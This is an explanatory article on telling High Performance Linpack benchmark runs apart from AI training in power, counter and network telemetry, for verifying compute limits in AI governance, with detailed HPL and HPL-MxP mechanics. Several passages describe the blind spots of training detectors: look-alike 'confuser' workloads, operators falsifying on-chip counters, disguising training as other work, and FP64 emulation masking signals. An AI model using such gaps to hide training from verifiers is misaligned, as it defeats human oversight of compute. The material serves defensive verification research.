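# Linpack benchmark runs and the detection of AI training

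## Why a Linpack run can look like AI training

High Performance Linpack (HPL) is a benchmark, a program run only to measure how fast a computer is. It solves one very large, dense system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. The TOP500, the standard list of the world's fastest supercomputers, ranks machines by their HPL speed and is published every June and November, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026). A mixed-precision version, HPL-MxP, does most of the calculation with shorter, less precise numbers and then restores 64-bit accuracy.

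Many machines on the list contain the kind of chip that companies also use to train AI models. Microsoft's Eagle, ranked seventh in June 2026, pairs Intel processors with NVIDIA's H100, according to IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world’s most powerful supercomputer* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports that 291 of the 500 systems had accelerators in November 2026. On such a machine, a Linpack run and the training of a large model can each keep thousands of processors at full load for hours. An outside observer who has only traces (records over time of quantities such as power draw, memory use and network traffic) must then work out which of the two is running.

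### Who has to decide, and what a mistake costs

Many proposals for governing AI would put conditions on large training runs. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) lists calls for audits, registration and outright prohibition above a set amount of computation. One draft international agreement would restrict large-scale training but allow inference, the everyday use of a finished model. To enforce such rules, inspectors need to be able to find out what the chips are doing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Seven would send inspectors on site, and four of those seven would also verify chip activity, using both mechanisms on the chip and instruments outside it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists classifying and verifying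 workloads among the problems still open.

Typically, a data center operator declares what its chips are running, and a verifier who does not trust the declaration checks it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes two ways to do this. The verifier can fit a classifier to labelled examples of permitted and prohibited work and apply it to the operator's chips. Or it can record the permitted work in advance and raise an alarm at anything that departs from the recordings.

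Resemblance to training matters most for the classifier, which must assign a Linpack run to one of its classes even if it was built without Linpack examples. A monitor built on recordings may well flag an unannounced Linpack run whether or not it resembles training, because the recordings don't include it. When Kimpson left a legitimate AI workload out of the recordings, the monitor flagged every stretch of it. An operator can prevent such alarms by declaring the benchmark beforehand and letting the verifier record it.

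*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that cloud companies classify their customers' largest computing jobs. Its simplest filter is based on what the customer orders, since someone who asks for tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast network is more likely than other customers to be training a large model. A Linpack run across a whole cluster of that size would meet the same criterion.

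Heim and colleagues also warned that even a 5% error rate may be too high in practice, given the possible consequences of wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator. At that rate, a provider would wrongly flag 50 of every 1,000 harmless jobs. The consequences could be worse under an international agreement. In the regime that Koopmanschap and Barten treat as technically sufficient, inspectors power off hardware wherever verification cannot provide assurance, so a research center could lose the use of its supercomputer because it ran a benchmark. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to tolerate more false alarms than a cloud provider, which has legitimate customers to keep.

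### The arithmetic that both workloads share

AI accelerators are chips designed for fast and efficient AI work. They are good at doing many simple calculations in parallel, which also makes them useful for graphics and scientific computing. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common kind. One computer in a data center, called a node, may hold several accelerators, and many linked nodes form a cluster. Recent accelerators contain tensor cores, units that multiply small blocks of matrices very quickly, usually in low precision. "Tensor core" is NVIDIA's name, but people also use it for other makers' equivalents.

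Tensor cores are built for one operation, general matrix-matrix multiplication (GEMM). To multiply a matrix of m rows and k columns by one of k rows and n columns, a chip computes m × n sums of k products each, or about 2mnk multiplications and additions. For square matrices with n rows, this is about 2n³ operations on only 3n² numbers, counting both inputs and the result. With n = 10,000, the chip performs about 6,700 operations per number. A well-written program can therefore reuse each number many times after fetching it from memory, so the arithmetic units are seldom idle and the chip runs close to its top speed throughout the multiplication.

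Training consists largely of this operation. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, holds what it has learned in large matrices of numbers called weights. Training repeats one cycle, the training step, a great many times:

- In the forward pass, the chips multiply the input by one weight matrix after another and compare the final result with the correct answer.
- In the backward pass, they work from the error back through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to it. Each weight matrix now calls for two multiplications where the forward pass needed one, because the chips must compute both the correction to those weights and the error to hand on to the layer before. A backward pass therefore takes about twice the arithmetic of a forward pass.
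- In the optimizer update, they change the weights. This takes only a few operations per weight, so the speed of the memory sets the pace. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, describe the update as quieter than the other two parts for that reason.

When many accelerators train one model together, they have to combine their corrections over the network before each update. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) model the result as heavy computing followed by communication at lower power, repeating about once a second.

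Linpack uses GEMM to solve linear equations. HPL does this by LU factorization, which rewrites the matrix as the product of a lower and an upper triangular matrix. Nearly all the arithmetic goes into multiplying two blocks and subtracting the product from the part of the matrix not yet factored.

### What an observer can record

The main kinds of evidence differ in what they cover and in how fast they follow a change.

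| Evidence | What it records | Time resolution |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip counters | Utilization, memory activity, power, temperature, clock speeds and traffic with the host computer, for each chip | One reading a second (Rahman and Tajdari) |
| Memory readings | How much of each chip's memory is in use | One reading a second, from the same counters |
| External current probe | Fluctuations in the current that one accelerator draws | 10 million samples a second (Gargiulo and Kulp); about 200,000 (Kimpson) |
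| Facility power meter | Total draw of everything behind the meter | At least 2 samples a second for detection (Kimpson and colleagues) |
| Network traffic | Amount, source, destination and timing of data sent between nodes | Depends on what the provider logs (Heim and colleagues) |

The on-chip counters are read through NVML, NVIDIA's management library, which does not measurably slow the work down. But the operator controls the software that reads them, so a dishonest operator could report false values. An external probe can belong to the verifier, but someone has to attach it to the machine. The probe that Gargiulo and Kulp used also has a lower limit of 34 cycles a second and does not register steady current, so it records rapid changes in current in great detail but not the average level.

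A facility meter is easier to install and guard, but it measures the combined power of everything in the building. Its averaging time matters as much as its sampling rate. If each reading is an average over one second, a rhythm of one cycle per second disappears because every reading covers a full cycle. Using simulated facility power, Kimpson and colleagues found that the averaging time had to be half a second or less. That limit still needs to be tested at a real site.

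*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) considers a harder setting, in which the verifier may not be able to trust the chip or its host computer, and looks for signs of use in computing times and memory delays. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) sets aside the type of computation and asks how much could have taken place, given a power trace. For a Linpack run, such an estimate could be correct and still not help, because the operations did take place but none of them trained a model.

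### What counts as a confuser

A confuser is a workload that is not AI training but leaves traces similar enough to training's to cause a false alarm. Whether a program is a confuser depends on the evidence available. For example, a Linpack run may look like training in a monthly power record but quite different in one that is more detailed or sampled more often.

Kimpson and colleagues, who speak of "confounds", explain that a detector's verdict depends only on the trace. If two workloads produce traces with the same statistical distribution, every detector will flag them equally often. If the distributions are merely similar, a standard result in statistics limits how much any detector's flagging rates for the two workloads can differ. The limit is the largest difference, over all sets of traces, between the two workloads' probabilities of producing a trace in the set. A better algorithm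 can bring a detector closer to this limit, but to exceed it the verifier needs another kind of trace.

To illustrate the danger, the researchers simulated several harmless loads with a training-like rhythm, including a repeating program unrelated to AI, and their detectors labelled nearly all of the traces as training. The simulation shows what would happen if such a load existed, but not how common such loads are, because the researchers made the repeating program from their own model of training, with gentler transitions between high and low power. Real benchmarks would have to be measured to find out whether they resemble training that closely.

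Two other cases are easy to mistake for confusers. In the first, an operator deliberately disguises a training run as another workload. The run is still training, so the risk is a missed detection. A confuser involves no such intent. Supercomputer operators run Linpack to test the machine or to enter the TOP500, and it resembles training only because the mathematics happens to be similar. In the second case, a research center trains a neural network of its own, for instance to predict the weather. A detector that labels this run as training is right, even if the model doesn't concern regulators. Whoever writes the rules decides whether to exempt such runs.

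### Why full load and high power do not settle it

Linpack and large-scale training both fill memory, as well as relying on GEMM. Linpack scores tend to rise with the size of the problem, so operators choose a matrix that takes up most of the available memory. A 64-bit number occupies 8 bytes, so a matrix with 100,000 rows and columns needs 80 gigabytes, the entire memory of one common version of the H100. Ten thousand such chips could together hold a matrix with up to 10 million rows and columns. Training fills memory with weights, gradients, optimizer state and intermediate results instead, but a reading of memory use shows only the total.

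Both workloads also make processors wait for one another. A training step cannot finish until the slowest accelerator has done its share. In HPL, processors have to wait for a freshly factored block of columns before they can apply it to their part of the matrix. Neither workload needs much external network traffic while it runs, and HPL generates its matrix on the machine itself. Heim and colleagues expected the largest training runs of 2024 to stand out by their tens of thousands of accelerators, fairly constant use of computing capacity, characteristic communication between nodes and little traffic with external networks. A Linpack run on an equally large cluster would also load the chips heavily for most of its length and exchange little traffic with external networks.

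Linpack runs also draw power on the same order as AI training. On the November 2026 list, JUPITER Booster in Germany, which uses NVIDIA's GH200 chips, draws 15.79 megawatts, and El Capitan in the United States, which uses AMD accelerators, draws 29.69 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 H100-class accelerators, so JUPITER draws as much as an AI cluster with nearly 16,000 of them. Power draw alone can mislead even when a machine has no accelerators. China's LineShine, first on the list, uses only ordinary processors, and at 42.22 megawatts it draws more than any of the other four machines above one exaflop (a billion billion calculations a second).

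Suppose an inspector has only each accelerator's utilization and power, averaged over an hour. NVIDIA defines utilization as the share of time in which at least one program was running on the chip. It doesn't depend on what the program computes, so it can be near 100% during both a Linpack run and AI training. Average power is not much better at distinguishing the two. As Kimpson and colleagues point out, power is the rate of operations multiplied by the energy each one uses, and a meter measures only the product. A chip can therefore draw the same power whether it performs fewer operations per second that each use more energy or more operations that each use less.

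A Linpack run and a training run will rarely draw exactly the same average power. But the power that training draws varies with the model, the chip and the way the developer divides the work, and a rule that catches training has to cover the whole range. A threshold low enough to do that is likely to catch a well-tuned Linpack run as well. Rahman and Tajdari designed their classifier to allow for this. It uses average power and utilization to identify workloads in "a training-like operating region", and other features to tell those workloads apart.

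## How HPL and HPL-MxP work

An observer needs to know the order in which each program computes, communicates and waits to tell Linpack from training by more than load and power. HPL follows much the same order on every machine because every run solves the same kind of problem, a system of N linear equations with N unknowns, written Ax = b. A is a square matrix of random numbers, b is a known column of numbers, and x is the column the program must find. The operator chooses N and a few settings that divide the work among the processors.

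### LU factorization on a small matrix

Three equations are enough to show the method:

```
2x + 5y + 3z = 21
4x + 2y + 2z = 14
2x + 3y + 6z = 26
```

HPL removes x from all equations but one, then y from all but one of the remaining equations. It first finds the largest number in the first column, 4, and moves its row to the top, a step called pivoting. Dividing the other numbers in the column by the largest one gives multipliers no greater than 1, which reduces the growth of rounding errors.

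Half the top row, subtracted from each of the other two, removes x from both. The top row, 4 2 2, becomes the first row of U, the upper triangular matrix. The two multipliers, ½ and ½, go into the first column of L, the lower triangular matrix. What is left is a matrix of two rows and two columns, the trailing matrix:

```
5  3     1/2                4  2
3  6  -  1/2  x  (2  2)  =  2  5
```

In its first column, 4 is already the largest number, so no rows change places. Subtracting half of 4 2 from 2 5 leaves a single number, 4, and the factorization is complete:

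```
       L                 U
 1    0    0         4   2   2
 1/2  1    0         0   4   2
 1/2  1/2  1         0   0   4
```

L times U gives the original matrix with its first two rows exchanged. The same exchange and subtractions turn the right-hand side into 14, 14, 12. The last equation is now 4z = 12, so z = 3. Substituting upward gives y = 2 and x = 1. According to Netlib's *HPL Algorithm*, the description that accompanies the software, HPL attaches the right-hand side b to the matrix as an extra column, so elimination updates b too and only the upward substitution remains.

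### One panel step

In the example, each step subtracted the product of one column and one row. On a matrix with millions of columns this would be slow, because the chip would do very little arithmetic for each number it fetched from memory. HPL therefore factors a block of columns, called a panel, before it updates the rest of the matrix. With a few hundred columns in the panel, the subtraction becomes a GEMM. The number of columns in a panel is the block size, NB.

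The program runs as many processes, often one for each accelerator, arranged in a grid of P rows and Q columns. HPL cuts the matrix into square blocks and assigns them to the processes in rotation. If each process held one solid region, those with the upper left part of the matrix would soon run out of work.

Goto, Ibeid and colleagues (2026), in *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora*, describe runs on Aurora, an Intel-based supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. They divide each panel step into five phases:

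1. In the panel factorization, the one column of processes that holds the next NB columns factors them as in the example. For every single column, these processes have to agree on the largest number. One step therefore contains NB small collectives, communication operations in which a whole group of processes takes part.
2. In the broadcast, the same processes send the factored panel along the rows of the grid to all the others. This phase involves no arithmetic.
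3. In the row swap, the processes carry out the panel's row exchanges in the remaining columns of the matrix. Rows that change places often belong to different processes, so this phase also uses the network.
4. In the triangular solve, they compute the next NB rows of U from the exchanged rows and the small triangular block at the top of the panel.
5. In the trailing update, each process multiplies its share of the panel by its share of the new rows of U and subtracts the product from its share of the trailing matrix. This is the GEMM, and it needs no communication.

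The next step does the same to a matrix with NB fewer rows and columns.

HPL overlaps its phases with a technique called look-ahead, because the accelerators would otherwise stand idle for much of each step. *Optimizing High-Performance Linpack for Exascale Accelerated Architectures* (Chalmers, Kurzak and colleagues, 2023) describes the technique in AMD's version of HPL, a variant of which ran on the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The accelerators first update only the columns that will form the next panel and pass them to the node's ordinary processor. While that processor factors the panel and the network distributes it, the accelerators update the rest of the matrix. The row swap would still leave the accelerators idle for a time, so AMD's version also splits the matrix into left and right parts and swaps the rows of one part while the accelerators update the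 other.

Chalmers and colleagues timed this on a single node built like Frontier's. For the first half of the panel steps, each step took exactly as long as the accelerator's computation, and GEMM typically made up 95% of that computation. Factorization and communication still took place but added no time. Unlike the training that Kimpson and colleagues modelled, a well-tuned HPL run therefore doesn't have to pause for communication until its later steps.

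On Aurora, by contrast, the accelerators do the GEMM while the CPUs handle panel factorization, row swaps and triangular solves, and data moves between them in the background. Two machines can therefore run the same benchmark with the same sequence of phases but differ in which chips are busy at each point.

### The operation count

When n rows and columns remain, the trailing update multiplies an n × NB matrix by an NB × n matrix, which takes about 2n² × NB operations. The total over all panel steps, as n falls from N to zero, is (2/3)N³. The rest of the work grows only with N², so it hardly matters when N is in the millions.

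A fuller formula for the number of operations in the factorization is (2/3)N³ − (1/2)N². For N = 3 it gives 13.5, close to the 13 operations in the example above (three divisions, five multiplications and five subtractions).

An HPL score is this standard count divided by the running time. The count is fixed in advance, so a program that used fewer operations would be credited with work it had not done. For this reason, the rules of HPC Challenge, a collection of benchmarks that includes HPL, forbid Strassen's algorithm, which multiplies large matrices with fewer operations. N therefore determines the amount of arithmetic in an HPL run almost exactly.

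### How HPL-MxP reaches 64-bit accuracy

HPL-MxP works in two parts, which Dongarra and Luszczek (2025) set out in *HPL-MxP Benchmark*.

The first part is an LU factorization using numbers of as few as 16 bits, the lowest precision allowed for the factors. An implementation may mix formats, for instance by factoring the panel in 32-bit arithmetic and doing the trailing update by multiplying 16-bit numbers and summing the products in 32 bits. Aurora's version stores the matrix in BF16, a 16-bit format accurate to only two or three significant digits (Kashi, Lu and colleagues, *Mixed-precision numerics in scientific applications*, 2024). Such factors give only a rough solution.

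The second part, iterative refinement, corrects it. According to *A Survey of Numerical Methods Utilizing Mixed Precision Arithmetic* (2020), the mathematician James Wilkinson programmed this method in the 1940s for an early computer, the ACE. It works even for a single equation, such as 3x = 1. Suppose the only available value for one third is 0.33. The first guess is then x = 0.33, which leaves a remainder of exactly 1 − 3 × 0.33 = 0.01. Multiplying this remainder by the same 0.33 gives a correction of 0.0033, so the second guess is 0.3333. Another round gives 0.333333. Each round reuses the same rough value for one third but adds two correct digits, because the program computes the remainder accurately.

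With a matrix, the remainder is b − Ax, called the residual. The program computes it in 64-bit arithmetic and uses the low-precision L and U to compute a correction from it. Solving with L and U takes only about 2N² operations, since the factorization, which takes far more work, is already done. But this simple form of refinement can stall or diverge if the matrix is ill-conditioned, meaning that small changes in the numbers cause large changes in the solution.

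Dongarra and Luszczek therefore recommend GMRES, the generalized minimal residual method. GMRES starts with the residual and repeatedly multiplies it by the matrix. Each multiplication yields a new column of numbers that could be part of the correction. After each one, GMRES finds the combination of all the columns so far that leaves the smallest residual.

On its own, GMRES would need many rounds. Dongarra and Luszczek report more than 700 for larger matrices. HPL-MxP reduces this number by using L and U as a preconditioner, which means that the program solves with L and U after every multiplication by A. Since L times U nearly equals A, the solve almost cancels the multiplication and leaves a much easier problem, for which a handful of rounds is usually enough.

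These rounds add very little arithmetic. Each round takes about 4N² operations to multiply by A and solve with L and U, so even 50 rounds on a matrix with 57.7 million rows would need only roughly five millionths as many operations as the factorization. Their share of the time is larger because they use slower 64-bit arithmetic and all processes repeatedly have to wait for one another. The factorization will still usually take up most of a large run.

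### Factoring without pivoting

HPL-MxP does not require pivoting. Leaving it out saves communication, because the implementation doesn't have to search for the largest numbers or exchange rows, but this is only safe with a suitable matrix. Dongarra and Luszczek factored random matrices with up to 46,340 rows in 64-bit arithmetic and compared the errors with and without pivoting. The errors were typically at least a hundred times larger without pivoting, and about 100,000 times larger in the worst cases.

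The remedy is to enlarge the numbers on the diagonal when generating the matrix, so that the program can safely divide by them. Based on their analysis, Dongarra and Luszczek suggest enlarging these numbers in proportion to √N. Enlarging them in proportion to N would be safer, but Dongarra and Luszczek reject this for official results because it makes the problem too easy. The other numbers become so small by comparison that they may vanish in low precision, and the solution can be predicted without much of the work the benchmark is supposed to measure.

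The *Rules* for HPL-AI, as HPL-MxP was formerly called, do not follow this advice. They require each diagonal entry to equal the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. For random entries, that sum grows in proportion to N.

*Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026) describes a diagnostic run of AMD's version of HPL-MxP on the MI250X, the accelerator in Frontier, in which the trailing updates received only zeros. The solution still passed the accuracy test, after four or five rounds of refinement instead of the usual three. AMD's version scales its matrix so that at least 99.9% of the 16-bit inputs to the trailing update are smaller than the smallest number the format can hold at full precision, and the MI250X treats such numbers as zero in its 16-bit matrix instructions. On the newer MI300A, the same updates operated on nonzero values.

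### What makes an HPL-MxP result valid

An HPL-MxP run must follow rules about both its method and its answer. The first part must be an LU factorization with about (2/3)N³ operations, and refinement may take at most 50 rounds. Dongarra and Luszczek also want the matrix to be hard enough that GMRES cannot reach the answer in fewer than 50 rounds without the LU factors.

The accuracy test takes the final x and measures how well it satisfies the original equations:

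```
         ||Ax - b||
-----------------------------  <  16
(||A|| ||x|| + ||b||) x N x ε
```

For a column of numbers, the double bars stand for the largest entry, ignoring its sign. For the matrix, they stand for the largest sum of absolute values in any row. The symbol ε is the relative rounding error of 64-bit arithmetic, 2⁻⁵³ or about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. The formula includes N so that the test works for a matrix of any size. For N = 57,693,696, the error left in the equations must be less than about one ten-millionth of ‖A‖ ‖x‖ + ‖b‖. Dongarra and Luszczek took this standard from HPL, so runs of both benchmarks must meet it.

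The test checks only the solution, which is why the MI250X run could pass. Passing shows that a run solved the equations, but not how heavily it used the tensor cores, so two valid runs of the same size could leave different traces.

The score is (2/3)N³ + (3/2)N² divided by the total time, including any rescaling of the matrix and the refinement but not the final accuracy check. The formula counts only the standard operations, not the extra ones that refinement needs. An HPL-MxP score in exaflop/s therefore shows how fast a machine solved the problem, and most of the operations are not 64-bit. How far it exceeds the machine's HPL score depends on the hardware. Goto and colleagues report a factor of 11.5 for Aurora. For LineShine, which has no accelerators, TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) gives 3.6.

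### Why the panel steps get shorter

Both benchmarks work on a shrinking matrix, and so their rhythm changes during the run. Suppose the machine performs the same number of operations per second from beginning to end. Let T be the total time and t the time elapsed. When n rows and columns remain, the work still to do is (2/3)n³ out of (2/3)N³. At constant speed, the share of work left equals the share of time left:

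```
(n/N)^3 = 1 - t/T,   so   n = N (1 - t/T)^(1/3)
```

The duration of a panel step is proportional to n², because its trailing update takes about 2n² × NB operations. Step duration therefore falls over the run as (1 − t/T)^(2/3). The first step lasts 3T × NB/N, three times the average.

The work is concentrated at the start. Half of the operations are done after the first 21% of the columns, when n/N is about 0.79. When half of the columns are done, n/N is 0.5 and only one eighth of the work remains, so the second half of the panel steps takes only the last eighth of the time.

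We can express this in seconds using Aurora's published settings. The last four rows of the table are calculated from those settings and the scores, assuming constant speed.

| | HPL | HPL-MxP |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 9,234 | 9,500 |
| Process grid (P × Q) | 162 × 342 | 152 × 125 |
| Size of the matrix (N) | 28,773,888 | 57,693,696 |
| Block size (NB) | 384 | 1,536 |
| Score | 1.012 exaflop/s | 11.64 exaflop/s |
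| Panel steps | 74,932 | 37,561 |
| Total time | about 4.4 hours | about 3.1 hours |
| First panel step | about 0.63 seconds | about 0.88 seconds |
| Last half of the panel steps | about 33 minutes | about 23 minutes |

The HPL-MxP matrix has twice as many rows and columns as the HPL matrix, but each number occupies 2 bytes instead of 8, so both matrices fill about 6.6 petabytes. Doubling the rows and columns multiplies the number of operations by eight, but HPL-MxP still finishes sooner because its score is more than eleven times as high.

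Goto and colleagues describe the runs as lasting for hours, which agrees with these estimates. Under the same assumption, the steps shorten as follows:

| Share of the time elapsed | Share of the panel steps done | HPL step | HPL-MxP step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.63 s | 0.88 s |
| 25% | 9% | 0.52 s | 0.73 s |
| 50% | 21% | 0.40 s | 0.55 s |
| 75% | 37% | 0.25 s | 0.35 s |
| 87.5% | 50% | 0.16 s | 0.22 s |
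| 99% | 78% | 0.03 s | 0.04 s |

Early in a run, a panel step on Aurora lasts nearly as long as the roughly one-second training cycle in the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues. Panel steps get shorter throughout the run, whereas training steps keep roughly the same length as long as the developers don't change the model, the amount of data per step or the hardware. The panel steps shorten slowly at first. In the HPL-MxP run, they would shorten by only 0.4% in the first minute and 11% in the first half hour. With one eighth of the time left, they would shorten by 3% in a single minute. Whether an observer could notice the change therefore depends on when the observation window falls as well as how long it is.

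### How constant the speed really is

Real machines slow down toward the end of a run. Goto and colleagues explain this with a simple model, which they use only to interpret their measurements. The GEMM time is proportional to the square of n, the width of the trailing matrix, while the times for panel factorization, broadcast and row swap are proportional to n. When the trailing matrix has shrunk to half its original width, the GEMM takes a quarter as long as at the start, but the other phases still take half as long. Eventually the GEMM is too short to hide the other phases, and the accelerators have to wait.

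On Aurora, the measured speed of the HPL-MxP run rose during a brief warm-up, stayed high for a long stretch and then declined gradually. In the HPL run, the GEMM took most of the time at first, and the speed dropped once row swaps took longer than the GEMM. It is therefore reasonable to treat the speed as constant for the long middle stretch but not for the end. Because a score is the average speed over the whole run, the machine must have been faster than its score for part of the time.

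The single-node test by Chalmers and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the difference. Their matrix had 256,000 rows and a block size of 512, which makes 500 panel steps. The node ran at 175 teraflop/s (trillion operations a second) in the early part and averaged 153 over the whole run. At constant speed, the first half of the steps would have taken 87.5% of the time. It took about 75%, so the second half lasted twice as long as it would have at constant speed. The two speeds account for this. Seven eighths of the operations take 56 seconds at 175 teraflop/s, and the whole run takes 73 seconds at an average of 153.

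If Aurora's HPL-MxP run slowed down in the same proportion, its first full-speed steps would have lasted about 0.77 seconds each instead of 0.88, and the second half of its steps would have taken about 46 minutes instead of 23. A run across thousands of nodes may well have an even longer tail. Chalmers and colleagues expect communication to take more time as nodes are added, while the computing time on each accelerator stays the same.

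## Arithmetic units and memory

Early in a Linpack run on a large machine, a panel step can last about as long as a training step. The two programs may still use different arithmetic units, and they fill the chip's memory with different data.

### Number formats

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its size, and a fraction that holds its digits. More bits allow more digits or a wider range, but the chip needs more circuitry for each multiplication and has to move more data. FP64 uses 64 bits and FP32 uses 32. The two common 16-bit formats divide their bits differently. FP16 keeps about three digits but can't hold anything above 65,504. BF16 keeps slightly fewer digits but covers the same range as FP32.

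| Format | Decimal digits | In HPL | In HPL-MxP | In transformer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | about 16 | all the arithmetic | refinement | hardly any |
| FP32 | about 7 | none | running sums; in some versions also panel factorization and triangular solves | running sums, optimizer update |
| FP16, BF16 | 2 to 3 | none | trailing update | most matrix multiplications |
| FP8 | about 1 | none | none in a valid run | matrix multiplications in many newer runs |
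| 4-bit formats | less than 1 | none | none in a valid run | matrix multiplications in some newer runs |

Neural networks tolerate rounding errors well, so developers have little reason to use 64-bit arithmetic to train them. Measured 64-bit activity should therefore be close to zero throughout training and high throughout an ordinary HPL run.

### Which counters show the format

The counters that every NVIDIA chip provides, including the nine that Rahman and Tajdari collected through NVML, do not break down the chip's work by number format.

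A second NVIDIA tool, the Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), provides the missing readings, and operators can leave it running alongside normal work. DCGM_FI_PROF_PIPE_FP64_ACTIVE is the share of clock cycles in which the 64-bit units were active, and DCGM_FI_PROF_PIPE_TENSOR_ACTIVE is the same share for the tensor cores. A high tensor-core reading doesn't rule out HPL, because HPL uses the H100's tensor cores to multiply 64-bit matrices. DCGM also has separate readings for 64-bit, 16-bit and integer work on the tensor cores. Rahman and Tajdari mention DCGM's tensor-core counter as a possible extra signal, but their classifier doesn't use it.

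Profilers, which are tools for finding out why a program is slow, give even more detail, but they greatly slow the program they measure. Rahman and Tajdari cite a monitoring system based on the profiler Nsight Compute that added between 1,200% and 5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take between 13 and 54 hours.

The 64-bit reading does not help distinguish HPL-MxP from AI training, because nearly all the benchmark's operations are 16-bit multiplications on the tensor cores, as in BF16 training. Both workloads add up the products in FP32.

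HPL-MxP ends with a 64-bit refinement phase. On Aurora, a 64-bit copy of the matrix would have taken 2.8 terabytes per node, more memory than a node has, so the program regenerates the matrix entries whenever refinement needs them. A 64-bit counter should register this phase, and nothing in transformer training resembles it. But the phase is comparatively short and comes only after hours of 16-bit work, so it can't help a monitor that has to classify the run from a window in the middle.

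### The 16-bit floor

For a time, HPL-MxP runs could use even lower precision, as AI training does. The April 2024 rules for HPL-AI give 16-bit multiplication as an example and set no lower limit. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, writes in his notes on the benchmark that FP8 submissions began to appear around the SC25 conference in November 2025. Tensor cores typically run twice as fast in FP8 as in FP16, so switching to FP8 roughly doubled a machine's score for solving the same problem to the same accuracy. The organizers then changed the rules, and Lockwood quotes the new wording: "The lowest allowed precision is 16-bit floating-point".

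The limit had some basis before the rule. Dongarra and Luszczek based their limit on numerical analysis in September 2025, although their introduction still refers to 16 bits "or lower".

Training, by contrast, has moved toward lower precision. ServerNews' *FP64 у вас ненастоящий*, a Russian trade report from January 2026, says that developers now train large language models with FP8 arithmetic, and that 8-bit and even 4-bit formats offer enough range for AI. An observer who can tell 8-bit from 16-bit tensor-core work could therefore use the 16-bit floor to rule out a valid HPL-MxP run after detecting hours of FP8 or 4-bit multiplication. Hours of 16-bit multiplication could come from either workload, since BF16 training remains common and FP8 training usually keeps some layers in BF16.

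The rule applies only to those who submit a result. An operator can still stress-test a new cluster with an FP8 version and not report the score.

### Emulated 64-bit arithmetic

Plain HPL could also lose the feature that distinguishes it from AI training if operators ran it with emulated 64-bit arithmetic. Emulation produces a 64-bit result from many multiplications of numbers with fewer bits. Katsuhisa Ozaki, of the Shibaura Institute of Technology in Japan, and his colleagues developed the two emulation methods that NVIDIA has adopted.

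Ozaki-I cuts each number into slices and multiplies the slices, much as 12 × 34 can be calculated by adding 10 × 30, 10 × 4, 2 × 30 and 2 × 4. According to NVIDIA's documentation for its version of HPL, a 64-bit number's 53 significant bits and its sign need seven 8-bit slices. Seven slices on each side make 49 pairs, but the products of the low-order slices are too small to affect the result, and leaving them out reduces the number of 8-bit matrix multiplications to 28.

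Ozaki-II works with remainders, as Mynavi News' *NVIDIA、芝浦工大発の計算手法をCUDAに採用* (2026) reports. For example, it can calculate 7 × 8 using the divisors 3, 4 and 5. Dividing 7 by each of them leaves remainders of 1, 3 and 2, and dividing 8 leaves 2, 0 and 3. Multiplying these in pairs and taking remainders again gives 2, 0 and 1. 56 is the only number below 60 that leaves those three remainders. The chip multiplies only remainders, which are always smaller than the divisors. NVIDIA's HPL uses 15 divisors by default, so about 15 multiplications of 8-bit matrices replace one in FP64.

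Fifteen 8-bit multiplications can be faster than one in FP64 because chipmakers have focused on low precision. *Performance and Numerical Aspects of Decompositional Factorizations with FP64 Floating-Point Emulation* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, can perform over 50 trillion operations a second in FP64 and over 1,500 trillion on 8-bit integers. For its successor, Blackwell, the figures are 40 trillion and nearly 5,000 trillion. Dividing 5,000 by 15 gives an upper limit of about 330 trillion emulated FP64 operations a second. Mynavi News reports up to 175 trillion on the B200, a Blackwell chip, which is still more than four times the native FP64 speed.

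The gap persists in NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin. ServerNews reports that it performs 33 trillion 64-bit operations a second natively and up to 200 trillion with emulation. Operators of the newest AI clusters therefore have the strongest reason to emulate.

NVIDIA's HPL uses the native units on Blackwell by default, but the operator can switch on emulation. TOP500 (2026) does not accept emulated results, since its submission rules exclude "methods that emulate floating-point arithmetic in software using integer arithmetic". A run for the list should therefore show heavy 64-bit activity, but an acceptance or stress test need not.

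There is little technical objection to emulated Linpack. Nicholas Malaya of AMD, quoted by ServerNews, calls the benchmark a prime example of a problem suited to emulation, because small changes in its input cause only small changes in the result. Tom's Hardware's *AMD attacks Nvidia's FP64 emulation at SC26* (2026) reports AMD's view that fewer than 10% of scientific workloads suit the technique well, and that dense linear algebra is the natural fit. AMD's concession about Linpack is more credible because the company sells a competing chip with fast native FP64 and would gain from finding fault with emulation.

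AMD also says that emulation can take up to three times as much memory. The increase may be much smaller for HPL, because the program has to slice only the inputs to each multiplication. In the trailing update, these inputs are a narrow block of columns and a narrow block of rows. The large matrix is the output, which the program can process in pieces.

Emulation would lower the 64-bit reading, but HPL still wouldn't look exactly like training, because its trailing update would move to the integer part of the tensor cores, while transformer training multiplies floating-point numbers. A counter for integer tensor-core work could still distinguish the two. Rubin may make them easier to distinguish, since it introduces a 12-bit integer format called TI16 that NVIDIA's mathematical library uses to speed up both Ozaki methods, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA ускорила эмуляцию FP64-вычислений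 на своих ИИ-чипах*.

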